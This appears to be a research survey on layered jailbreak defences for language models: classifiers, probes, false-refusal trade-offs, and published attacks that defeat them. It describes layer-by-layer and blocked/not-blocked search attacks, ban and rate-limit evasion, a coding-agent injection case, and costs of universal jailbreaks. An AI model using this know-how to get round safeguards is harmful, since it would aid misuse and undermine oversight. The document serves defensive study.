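The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, there is about a 12% chance of finding one or none even with no improvement. The tests also differed, because the researchers changed the payments and half of the questions along the way, and the designs protected different Claude models. Testing found eight vulnerabilities across the three newer designs in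 almost a million queries. This combined result is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps than the result for any single design.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct if the baseline is the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when compared with the older pair as rebuilt for the new tests. The two designs in between refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from what the paper calls a shadow deployment, a trial in which a new system normally runs alongside the live one without affecting customers.

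In over 1,700 hours of testing, no paid tester got the final system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. No paid tester managed this against the cascade of two classifiers either, but outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests will end up with classifiers that suit those tests, and that people must keep attacking the system by hand. They also found that ordinary software bugs can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

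### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind. The probes read only the customer's input to Google's main language model, Gemini, and look for requests to help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any filter to identify because people who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

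Long inputs were the first obstacle. The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, and it missed 99% of attacks buried in very long inputs, some around a million tokens, because a few harmful sentences barely change an average over that much text. A probe that scores stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest score missed only 3% of the long attacks. But a long text offers many chances for one misleadingly high score, and one variant that caught every long attack also flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

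The researchers compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model working from written instructions. Neither was better throughout:

| Type of harmful input | Share missed by the probe | Share missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |
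| Requests wrapped in known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that another AI rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and Gemini decides the cases in between. With Gemini deciding about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error overlap. Google has put probes of this kind into live versions of Gemini. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and every method they tried missed some publicly known jailbreaks.

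### Why two layers miss the same attack

The beta-factor model uses a single number to represent the share of misses that have a common cause. In an AI pipeline, that cause is often identifiable.

The layers may come from the same base model. Anthropic's 2025 prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a probe is tied even more closely to the model whose activations it reads. If the model mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, its activations may reflect the same mistake. Anthropic argues that activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's final answer, which is plausible but depends on how hard attackers have tried. Sharing a base model also has an advantage, because a filter as capable as the model it guards should be able to decode whatever the model can, while a smaller one may not. Sharma and colleagues found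 that larger classifiers were consistently more robust. Using a publicly available model as a filter has no such advantage, and McKenzie and colleagues advise developers against it because attackers can obtain the same model.

Shared training data is another reason the layers fail together. Anthropic's probes and text classifiers learn from examples generated from the same constitution and collection of known jailbreaks, so a trick missing from the collection is new to all of them. In one set of experiments, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on another classifier's scores, so it could have learned that classifier's mistakes.

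Layers can also fail together because of limits on what they can read. The paired classifiers of 2025 each read one half of the exchange, and an attack that split its meaning between the two halves got past both. The exchange classifier fixes this within a single conversation. But every layer described so far judges one conversation at a time, so none can detect an attack on a hospital spread over four accounts.

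Finally, the layers may share a definition of harm, and where that definition is wrong or vague, adding more filters that follow it will not help. The constitution for chemical weapons lists "Hacking into hospitals" among its harmless examples, because Anthropic wanted a classifier for one danger only. Ten filters trained on that list would all let the hospital request through, as intended. Borderline cases cause more trouble, because people disagree about them. When Timm and colleagues had pairs of specialists rate their test questions, the specialists partly disagreed about which of the chemistry and explosives questions were clearly harmful.

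Cunningham and colleagues provide some direct evidence on overlap. They ran their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming and compared how the classifiers ranked them from least to most suspicious. The rankings of a probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the text classifier also reduced attack success much more than averaging those of two text classifiers. So a layer that reads something different seems to add more than another layer of the same kind. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges they used to measure it, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the text classifier.

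A developer needs to know what share of one layer's misses the next layer also misses. Neither agreement between rankings nor separate miss rates can provide that share. In Google's table, the probe missed 42.5% of the requests rewritten as stories and Gemini missed 20.7%. If those misses were independent, about 8.8% of the requests would get past both. But the true figure could be anything from zero, if they never miss the same request, to 20.7%, if the probe misses everything that Gemini does.

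### What three filters do to honest customers

Each added layer can also refuse harmless requests. Suppose that a developer has three filters, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The outcome depends on how many filters have to flag a request before the system blocks it:

| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests refused |
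|---|---|---|
| One filter used alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of the three flags it | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| At least two of the three flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Defence in depth usually means the rule in the table's second row, which almost triples false refusals. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, moving from one filter to three stops about ten more of them but refuses almost 20,000 more legitimate requests. The developer can return false refusals to 1% by making each filter less sensitive. If each filter then misses 20% of harmful requests, 0.8% get through all three, which is far fewer than with one filter but eight times the 0.1% in the table.

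False alarms overlap in practice, as misses do. When one filter wrongly flags a hard chemistry question, the next often does too. If all three wrongly flagged exactly the same requests, the total false alarm rate would stay at 1%. But filters that similar would probably also miss mostly the same harmful requests, so three would catch little more than one.

Anthropic's cascade is closer to the last row of the table. The second classifier only receives traffic that the probe flags and cannot correct the probe's misses, so the probe has to be oversensitive. It flags about 5.5% of traffic, over a hundred times more than the system refuses.

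The best rule depends on how a developer weighs missed attacks against false refusals. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues count each percentage point of false refusals on ordinary traffic as heavily as ten points of missed attacks. With those weights, blocking a request when any of the three filters flags it is worse than using one filter alone. It stops 9.9 points more attacks but adds 1.97 points of false refusals, which count as 19.7. Requiring two flags out of three both misses fewer attacks and causes fewer false refusals than the single filter.

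## What probing reveals to an attacker, and how defenders limit it

Three independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests let one in a thousand through, as long as the attacker sends requests without learning from earlier results. Real attackers probe the system, using the result of each request to choose the next one. This feedback can undo most of the benefit of having several layers.

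Suppose a combination lock has three wheels, and a random turn sets any one wheel correctly once in 100 tries. If the thief learns only whether the lock opens, all three wheels have to be right at once, which takes about 100 × 100 × 100 = 1 million tries. If each wheel clicks when it is right, the thief can leave it there and turn the next, so opening the lock takes about 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 tries. A fourth wheel would raise the average from 1 million tries to 100 million for the silent lock, but only from 300 to 400 for the clicking lock.

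If a pipeline reveals which layer blocked a request, an attacker can work on the layers one at a time, so the effort for each layer adds up instead of multiplying. This largely holds even when the layers run in a fixed order. The attacker can't test the output filter until a request gets past the input filter, but they can then keep the wording that worked and vary the rest. Getting past one layer can make the rest of the attack harder, however, because wording that gets a request past a filter may also confuse the model and spoil its answer.

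### When the attacker can see which layer objected

An attacker who can see which safeguard blocked a request can work on the safeguards one at a time. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this approach on a pipeline with three layers. An open model, Qwen3-14B, answered the questions, and a smaller one, Gemma 2, filtered both inputs and outputs. Conventional attacks had a 0% success rate, but the layer-by-layer attack broke the pipeline on 71% of questions. A question counted as broken if any of 40 rewordings produced an answer that an automated judge gave its highest rating for harm, so the share of individual attempts that worked must have been lower than 71%.

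The parts of the layered attack interfered with one another. With the filters switched off, it got fewer harmful answers than a conventional attack, because the wording aimed at the filters made the model less helpful. Four versions of the attack also differed widely in overall success, although all their parts worked on their own.

The researchers then tested an attack without seeing which layer of the target pipeline blocked it. They developed the attack on a different pipeline of their own, and it succeeded on 33% of the questions when used on the target. This figure probably somewhat overstates what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers saved time by first checking candidate attacks against the target's separate filters. Even so, hiding which layer blocked an attack did not make the pipeline safe. The transferred attack took 15 hours of computing on a high-end chip, compared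 with 507 for the layer-by-layer attack. It also sent the target only the 40 rewordings of each question, so a provider watching for unusual traffic would have less to notice.

These filters were small and read each answer only once it was complete. The researchers expect the transferred attack to fail against an output filter that reads the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. But they could also learn which component had blocked a request in two deployed systems. When they tested Claude Opus 4, its programming interface disclosed this directly, and with GPT-5 they could infer it from indirect signs over several queries. They found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking one component at a time.

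### When the attacker sees only "blocked" or "not blocked"

Concealing the layer would have done little against an attack that UK AISI published in February 2026. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) describe an automated search whose only feedback from each query is whether the classifier blocked it. In November 2025 they ran it against two systems that guard against biological misuse: the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier on GPT-5.

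| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries needed to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many of the expected technical details an answer contained, and the averages leave out attempts that returned nothing. With basic follow-up prompting, the average for the Constitutional Classifiers rose to 68%. The search had not used the questions in the final test, so the jailbreak it produced in both cases was universal.

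One yes-or-no verdict reveals very little, but 660,000 of them reveal a lot, and each cost the researchers about a twentieth of a cent. Better classifiers made the search longer, but not much more expensive. The researchers needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries to defeat a prompted classifier built on a small OpenAI model, and more than twenty times as many to defeat the two commercial systems. At these prices, the extra queries cost a few hundred dollars.

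Davies and colleagues also had only one difficult layer to defeat. They got past the models' own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had already found, so they could concentrate on the classifier. Uniform refusals make the attacker's work multiply across layers again only if at least two layers are hard to get past. If one layer is easy, the attacker gets past it first and knows which layers remain.

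The low prices do not cover most of what the attack required. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary of the work, the attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. A novice could not do this, and Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled people. That protection would weaken if someone released a working program. UK AISI has published neither its code nor the jailbreaks, and has withheld some details of the method.

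The researchers also used accounts that were exempt from bans. They write that so many blocked queries would probably have led to the closure of ordinary accounts. They did not use the automated search on the main models' refusals or test classifiers whose verdicts vary strongly at random. Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced the attack before publication and developed countermeasures. Anthropic's early analysis suggests that probes may resist the attack better than text classifiers. That would be consistent with the argument for combining layers that work differently, but the paper gives no figures for the comparison.

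### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

Many published attack success rates come from fixed tests, in which evaluators run a set of known attacks against a defence and count how many work. These tests are easy to run and allow fair comparisons between models. But the attacks usually come from work on other systems, and the developer may have trained the defence on similar attacks. The developer can also keep adjusting the defence until the attacks fail, while the attacks stay the same.

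In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection to measure how much attackers gain by adapting. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose whichever of their attack methods seemed most likely to beat each defence and let it keep improving. The attacks then succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

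Two of the defences add instructions that remind the model what the user asked for. On a fixed test, attacks on them succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a defence that trains the model on past attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the most resistant one 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks, but Nasr and colleagues consider filters worth having because they block unsophisticated attackers.

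They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. Counting any participant's success favours the humans, but a real defender also faces many attackers.

These results refute claims that a defence blocks every attack. They are much weaker evidence about how long a defence delays an attacker, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave themselves ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. When they attacked the filters, their search also received each filter's confidence score, which gives an attacker far more information than a bare refusal. Three of the four filters were small models, so the rates provide little evidence about the classifiers that guard Claude or GPT-5.

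In earlier work on image classifiers, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier go wrong. They described the attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The inventors of those defences had tried to test them adaptively, so a test described as "adaptive" can still miss attacks that work. Inventors may conclude that a defence is strong when they have only run out of ideas for attacking it.

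Attackers can now partly automate adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had held that this was impossible, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, AI coding assistants read the code of three recent defences, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to each defence. Success rates rose by up to 50–60%. UK AISI's search needed no access to code, but experts had to build the search first.

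### A coding agent that scored 0.00%

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on its user's computer. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks actions for which the agent would otherwise ask the user's permission, and blocks dangerous ones. The attacker here is an outsider who leaves something harmful for the agent to find, and the user is the victim. The attacker's testing poses the same problem as it does with misuse.

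Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks came from a search against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the new models or to the classifier.

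The test could show very little about auto mode itself, because Anthropic's latest models had an average failure rate of only 0.09% with no extra safeguards, leaving the classifier almost nothing to stop. The number of scenarios also matters more than the number of attempts. Attackers do not choose their methods at random, but even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, a perfect score would still be compatible with about 4% of attacks working, at the 95% confidence level.

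Anthropic also reports less flattering figures in the same announcement. The classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands Anthropic showed it. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These figures can all be correct because each describes a different set of attacks.

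Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked between 60% and 80% of the time, depending on the variant. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent ran the attacker's code on the user's machine. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command, so the extra layer made the damage worse.

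Rehberger's result is consistent with the 0.00% because his attack was of a different kind. Willison later accepted a reader's point that it was not a classic prompt injection, since the agent never obeyed an instruction planted by the attacker. A collection of prompt injections, however large, would not have included it. Crosley's blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports Anthropic's reply that the classifier is a best-effort convenience and cannot be expected to catch a determined attacker's chain of harmless-looking steps. According to the post, Anthropic said the real boundary is isolating the agent from the rest of the computer. This position is reasonable, but a customer who had seen only the 0.00% might have expected more from the classifier.

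Other evidence suggests that models are getting harder to fool. Willison (2026) also reports a challenge in which 2,000 people sent emails to an AI assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to make it reveal a secret, and all 6,000 attempts failed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor. But participants in the email challenge averaged only three attempts each, which left little room to learn from failure. UK AISI's search made over a hundred times as many attempts as that whole challenge, and each could draw on the ones before it.

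### Giving the attacker less to learn from

The cheapest remedy is to make all refusals look alike. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the main model could write the refusal even when a filter made the decision. They also advise running flagged requests through every stage, because a quick refusal reveals that an early layer was responsible. The computing cost should be small in normal use. If a system refuses one request in 2,000, finishing the work on those requests adds about 0.05% to the bill. The larger drawback is for honest customers. A chemist who gets an unexplained refusal can't tell whether to reword the question or ask for an exemption, and a company's programmers can't tell which part of their software set off the filter.

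Hiding the filter's verdict altogether is much harder, because attackers can see whether they got the help they asked for. To conceal a block, a provider would have to return a plausible but useless answer. That might waste weeks of an attacker's time, but it might do the same to an honest scientist whose question the filter had misjudged. A wrong answer about a dangerous chemical could also injure someone, and few providers would want to face the resulting lawsuit.

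Delay is more practical. If a provider held back each verdict for one minute, and the attacker needed every verdict before choosing the next query, the 660,000 queries would take about 15 months. Attackers can shorten this by sending many queries at once. Ordinary customers would not tolerate a minute's wait, so a provider could use long delays only on accounts that already look suspicious. It could also delay bans instead of verdicts and close accounts in batches, which makes it harder for attackers to work out what triggered the bans but leaves the accounts working in the meantime.

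Defenders can also make verdicts less consistent by choosing at random between two similarly trained classifiers. Davies and colleagues report a preliminary finding from Anthropic that this may improve robustness, even against an attack that can beat either classifier alone. The attacker can't be sure whether the verdict changed because of the new wording or because a different classifier judged it. But random selection also helps an attacker who resends the same request. If only one of the two classifiers misses a request, it gets through half the time, and an attacker who sends it three times has an 87.5% chance of success.

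Defenders can also make it harder for attackers to study one layer separately. McKenzie and colleagues advise companies not to release their filter models, or close relatives of them, and not to offer them as a separate moderation service. Results from Nasr and colleagues suggest how much secrecy helps one defence against prompt injection. Their search beat it 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full information. But secrecy also makes a defence harder for outsiders to test, and Nasr and colleagues urge developers to make their defences easy for people to attack. A company can get part of both benefits by giving invited testers the details that it keeps from the public.

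Auto mode separates its layers by giving them different inputs. According to veganmosfet's *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (2026), its classifier receives the commands that the agent tries to run but not the material that comes back, so an attacker cannot plant instructions for the classifier in a web page. However, this leaves the classifier with less information when a harmless-looking command acts on a harmful file. Anthropic uses separate probes to scan the incoming material.

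### What rate limits and bans cost the attacker

All these measures make each query less informative, while rate limits and bans reduce the number of queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attacker who needs 660,000 would take 660 days on one account or 10 days on 66 accounts. A business that runs AI agents may send 1,000 queries in an hour, so the limit has to vary by customer. Attackers will then look for accounts with higher limits.

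Bans hurt more, because a search of this kind runs into so many blocks. The following estimate is only an illustration. Assume that UK AISI's attack on the Constitutional Classifiers had run on ordinary accounts, that the classifier flagged half of its 660,000 queries, and that the provider banned an account after 50 flags:

660,000 × 0.5 ÷ 50 = 6,600 accounts

If an account cost $5 to set up, the accounts would cost $33,000, a hundred times the $330 that UK AISI spent on queries. The assumption that half the queries are flagged has some support. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), a paper on attacks that learn only a classifier's decision, puts the flagged share of queries in existing attacks at about half. But attackers who expect bans would try to set off fewer flags. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, redesigned attacks of this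 type and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.3. If the same savings were possible against a language model's classifier, which nobody has shown, the estimate would change as follows:

| Flagged queries | Accounts needed if a ban follows 50 flags | Accounts needed if a ban follows 10 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 330,000 (half of all queries) | 6,600 | 33,000 |
| 220,000 (1.5 times fewer) | 4,400 | 22,000 |
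| About 45,000 (7.3 times fewer) | About 900 | About 4,500 |

Avoiding flags can require far more queries in total, as it did for some of Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks. *Rewriting the Budget* describes stealthy attacks that send around a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If accounts were banned after 50 flags, such an attacker would lose only two accounts per million queries. But with a limit of 1,000 queries a day, a million queries would take 1,000 days on one account. Bans and rate limits therefore work better together, because an attacker who triggers fewer flags has to send more queries.

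A strict ban threshold also catches honest customers. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 2,000, a customer will have about 50 false flags after 100,000 exchanges, which a large business might reach in days. Counting the share of exchanges flagged is fairer than counting the number, because it distinguishes an account with half its exchanges flagged from an account with one in 2,000 flagged. Looking for runs of similar queries can also mistake innocent repetition for probing. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tried this method on image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives successive stills from a security camera as an example of innocent repetition.

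The timing of a ban matters as much as the threshold. While searching for a universal jailbreak, an attacker triggers thousands of flags and may still have nothing usable. After finding one, the attacker can use it from a new account while triggering very few flags, or pass it to someone who has never been flagged. The estimate of 6,600 accounts also assumes that the provider judges each account separately. If the provider can recognise after the first few hundred bans that the accounts belong to one search, it can close the rest before the search finishes.

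## How much time and money it takes to break deployed systems

Several groups have attacked deployed systems and recorded the time and money they needed to find a working jailbreak, so these figures are better known than the number of accounts an attacker would lose to bans, which is still assumed.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, experts from the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for it in every round of testing, often within hours. FAR.AI began testing it the week after the launch and found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attacks. The two teams used different kinds of attack and had different information about the safeguards. Differences like these account for much of the variation in published figures.

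The main measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the leaderboard Timm and colleagues produced at FAR.AI.

| Test | Attacker | Budget | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, two systems released six months apart (2024–2025) | Human experts | As long as it took | A jailbreak that works across biological misuse requests | 10 minutes for the first system, over 7 hours for the second |
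| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 (up to July 2026) | Human experts with inside information | Several rounds | A universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests | Found in every round, often within hours |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Automated search | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Share of hacking tasks completed despite the safeguards | 10% for the best attack, 0% after fixes |
| Timm and colleagues, four models (July 2026) | Software combining known techniques at random | 1,000 attacks | At least 75% of the requests in one domain | 63 for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
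| Timm and colleagues, the same models | One expert choosing the combinations | 500 attacks | The same | 385 for Grok 4.5, 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, none for the other two |

### Hours of expert work

The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Its report compares two of these systems. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a public attack. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, because no public attack was good enough and the expert had to invent a new one. This increase came after companies had added new layers such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

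The sample is only two systems, which the institute doesn't name. The ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public attack, and the seven hours exclude the expert's years of practice. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Its researcher Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". He also says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress. If both sides improve at the same speed, the measured time will stay the same even though the system has become much harder for everyone outside the team to break.

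Jailbreak times differ widely between domains. In one model that Davies describes, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Biology is better defended because companies have built extra classifiers for it, and because fewer honest customers need the same information, so a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI reports a similar gap for GPT-5.6, where the monitoring system's recall on deliberately difficult test cases was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity.

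More capable models are not reliably harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute took attacks from the Agent Security Challenge, a public competition it ran with the security firm Gray Swan, and compared each model's resistance to them with its score on the GPQA science questions. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the large improvements in resistance to money and effort spent on defences. The competition is a useful check on the timings because its attackers were members of the public, but its results are success rates, which give little indication of how long any one attacker would need.

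The institute's later tests concern cyberattacks. It needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute information a real attacker would not have: the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI says it has worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

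The seven hours for biology in 2025 and the six hours for cyberattacks in 2026 measure different safeguards, so they don't establish a trend. Nobody has published how much longer the institute would have needed with GPT-5.6 without the inside information. The timings do show that a small team of specialists can break such safeguards within days, at least when the provider cooperates and doesn't ban them.

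### Combining known tricks by machine

Timm and colleagues wanted a test they could apply the same way to every company's model. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Each technique does one job, such as framing the request or disguising its wording, and there are over 100 million valid combinations. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the techniques that had worked best in the past.

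Their test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so they used three rounds:

1. Each attack gets eight requests from a domain and has to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors get 24 new requests and have to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks get all 72. An attack that succeeds on at least 75% of them is universal in that domain.

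Random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 about once in 16 attacks and for Gemini 3.1 Pro about once in 56, counting any attack that was universal in at least one of the domains. The red-teamer's attacks were universal 77% of the time against Grok and 46% of the time against Gemini. The researchers describe this as roughly ten times as many jailbreaks, but the red-teamer had only half as many attempts, so the success rate per attempt was about 12 times that of random search for Grok and 26 times for Gemini. Someone with that red-teamer's experience could expect to break either model within the first few combinations.

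None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or against their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the first round, the researchers ran Fable 5 and Sol with less reasoning than their predecessors. Less reasoning generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, so the result for Fable 5 and Sol is a little more convincing.

The 75% threshold is stricter than it sounds because the automated grader that decided which answers were harmful missed some real successes. When people checked 600 of its verdicts, they found it had missed about 24% of them. If it misses that many throughout, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher. The grader's misses matter less for the strong models, because people read 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real jailbreaks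 after rechecking the disputed cases.

Biology was again the exception, with random search finding no universal jailbreak even for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is probably because both companies had a working filter for biology requests and left other domains largely to the model's own refusals. When the same requests were sent without a jailbreak, Google's system rejected 97% to 100% of the biology requests before the model produced anything, and Grok's rejected 81% to 83%. Both systems rejected 0% of the explosives and cyberattack requests at that stage.

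That explanation is incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol's system also rejected at most 3% of plain chemistry requests at this stage, yet no chemistry attack succeeded against it. Sol has later layers too, including classifiers that can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it. Grok's system rejected 39% of the chemistry requests, but attackers still got through, so a filter that stops plain requests must also recognise disguised ones to be useful.

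Newer versions were not always harder to jailbreak. The number of the red-teamer's attacks that were universal in biology fell from ten against Grok 4.3 to none against Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### From test results to a price

FAR.AI's headline figures are $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each is the money spent on random search against the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Working backwards, total spending was about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Almost all of it went to the companies' fees for using their models. These figures exclude the cost of building the toolkit and replacing banned accounts.

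In an appendix, Timm and colleagues calculate the cost more carefully for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it is reliable. They assume the attacker takes candidate attacks from the list in random order.

1. **Screening.** The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four.
2. **Confirmation.** A candidate that passes gets 103 requests in total and has to succeed on 75% of them. With 103 requests, a candidate that really works only 75% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing as better than that, while one that works 85% of the time has an 80% chance of being recognised as better.
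3. **Stopping.** The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes both tests.

The expected cost is then:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × R

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the average chance that a candidate survives screening, *N* is the number of candidates, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. *R* corrects for candidates that are minor variations on one idea. It equals 1 if the successful candidates are all different and grows as they become more alike.

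Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of the candidates survive screening, and 50 out of 1,000 would pass both tests. Each candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker needs to try about 20 candidates. That makes 350 attempts, or $35. If *R* is 2, the estimate doubles to $70.

The correction is debatable. An attacker who draws candidates at random finds the first working one just as quickly if the working ones are similar. Similarity matters more afterwards, because the developer may be able to block all the variations with one fix.

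By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology. An attacker who skips the screening pays much more, up to $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini. The researchers got the same cost ranking of models with every calculation setting they tried, with Grok the cheapest to break.

The order of domains is less stable between the two calculations. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 by the simple division. By the careful method, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four breakable domains, so a regulator deciding which safeguards to worry about first would get opposite answers. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical results don't support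 this if "attack" means a universal jailbreak, because no attack was universal in biology and most attacks found by random search worked in only one domain.

### What "more than $14,200" means

The formula gives no usable cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No candidate passed, so *W* is close to zero and the cost goes to infinity. The researchers instead replace *W* with a value from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If 1,000 independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 333 candidates on average, and the researchers put the cost at $14,200.

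They describe this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. That overstates the result, because the calculation sets a minimum for the average cost, and a particular attacker may spend less. If 3 in 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who tries 333 has about a 63% chance of finding one for $14,200 or less.

The same $14,200 bound appears wherever the search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, and whether or not the attacker screens candidates first. The formula would normally give different bounds in these cases because the companies charge different prices. The bound mainly reflects how many attacks the researchers tried, so it can't show whether Claude's biology safeguards are stronger than Grok's.

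Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, whose text was fixed before the test began. They excluded methods that adjust to the target's responses, because running such a search for so many models and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where static attacks stop making progress. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

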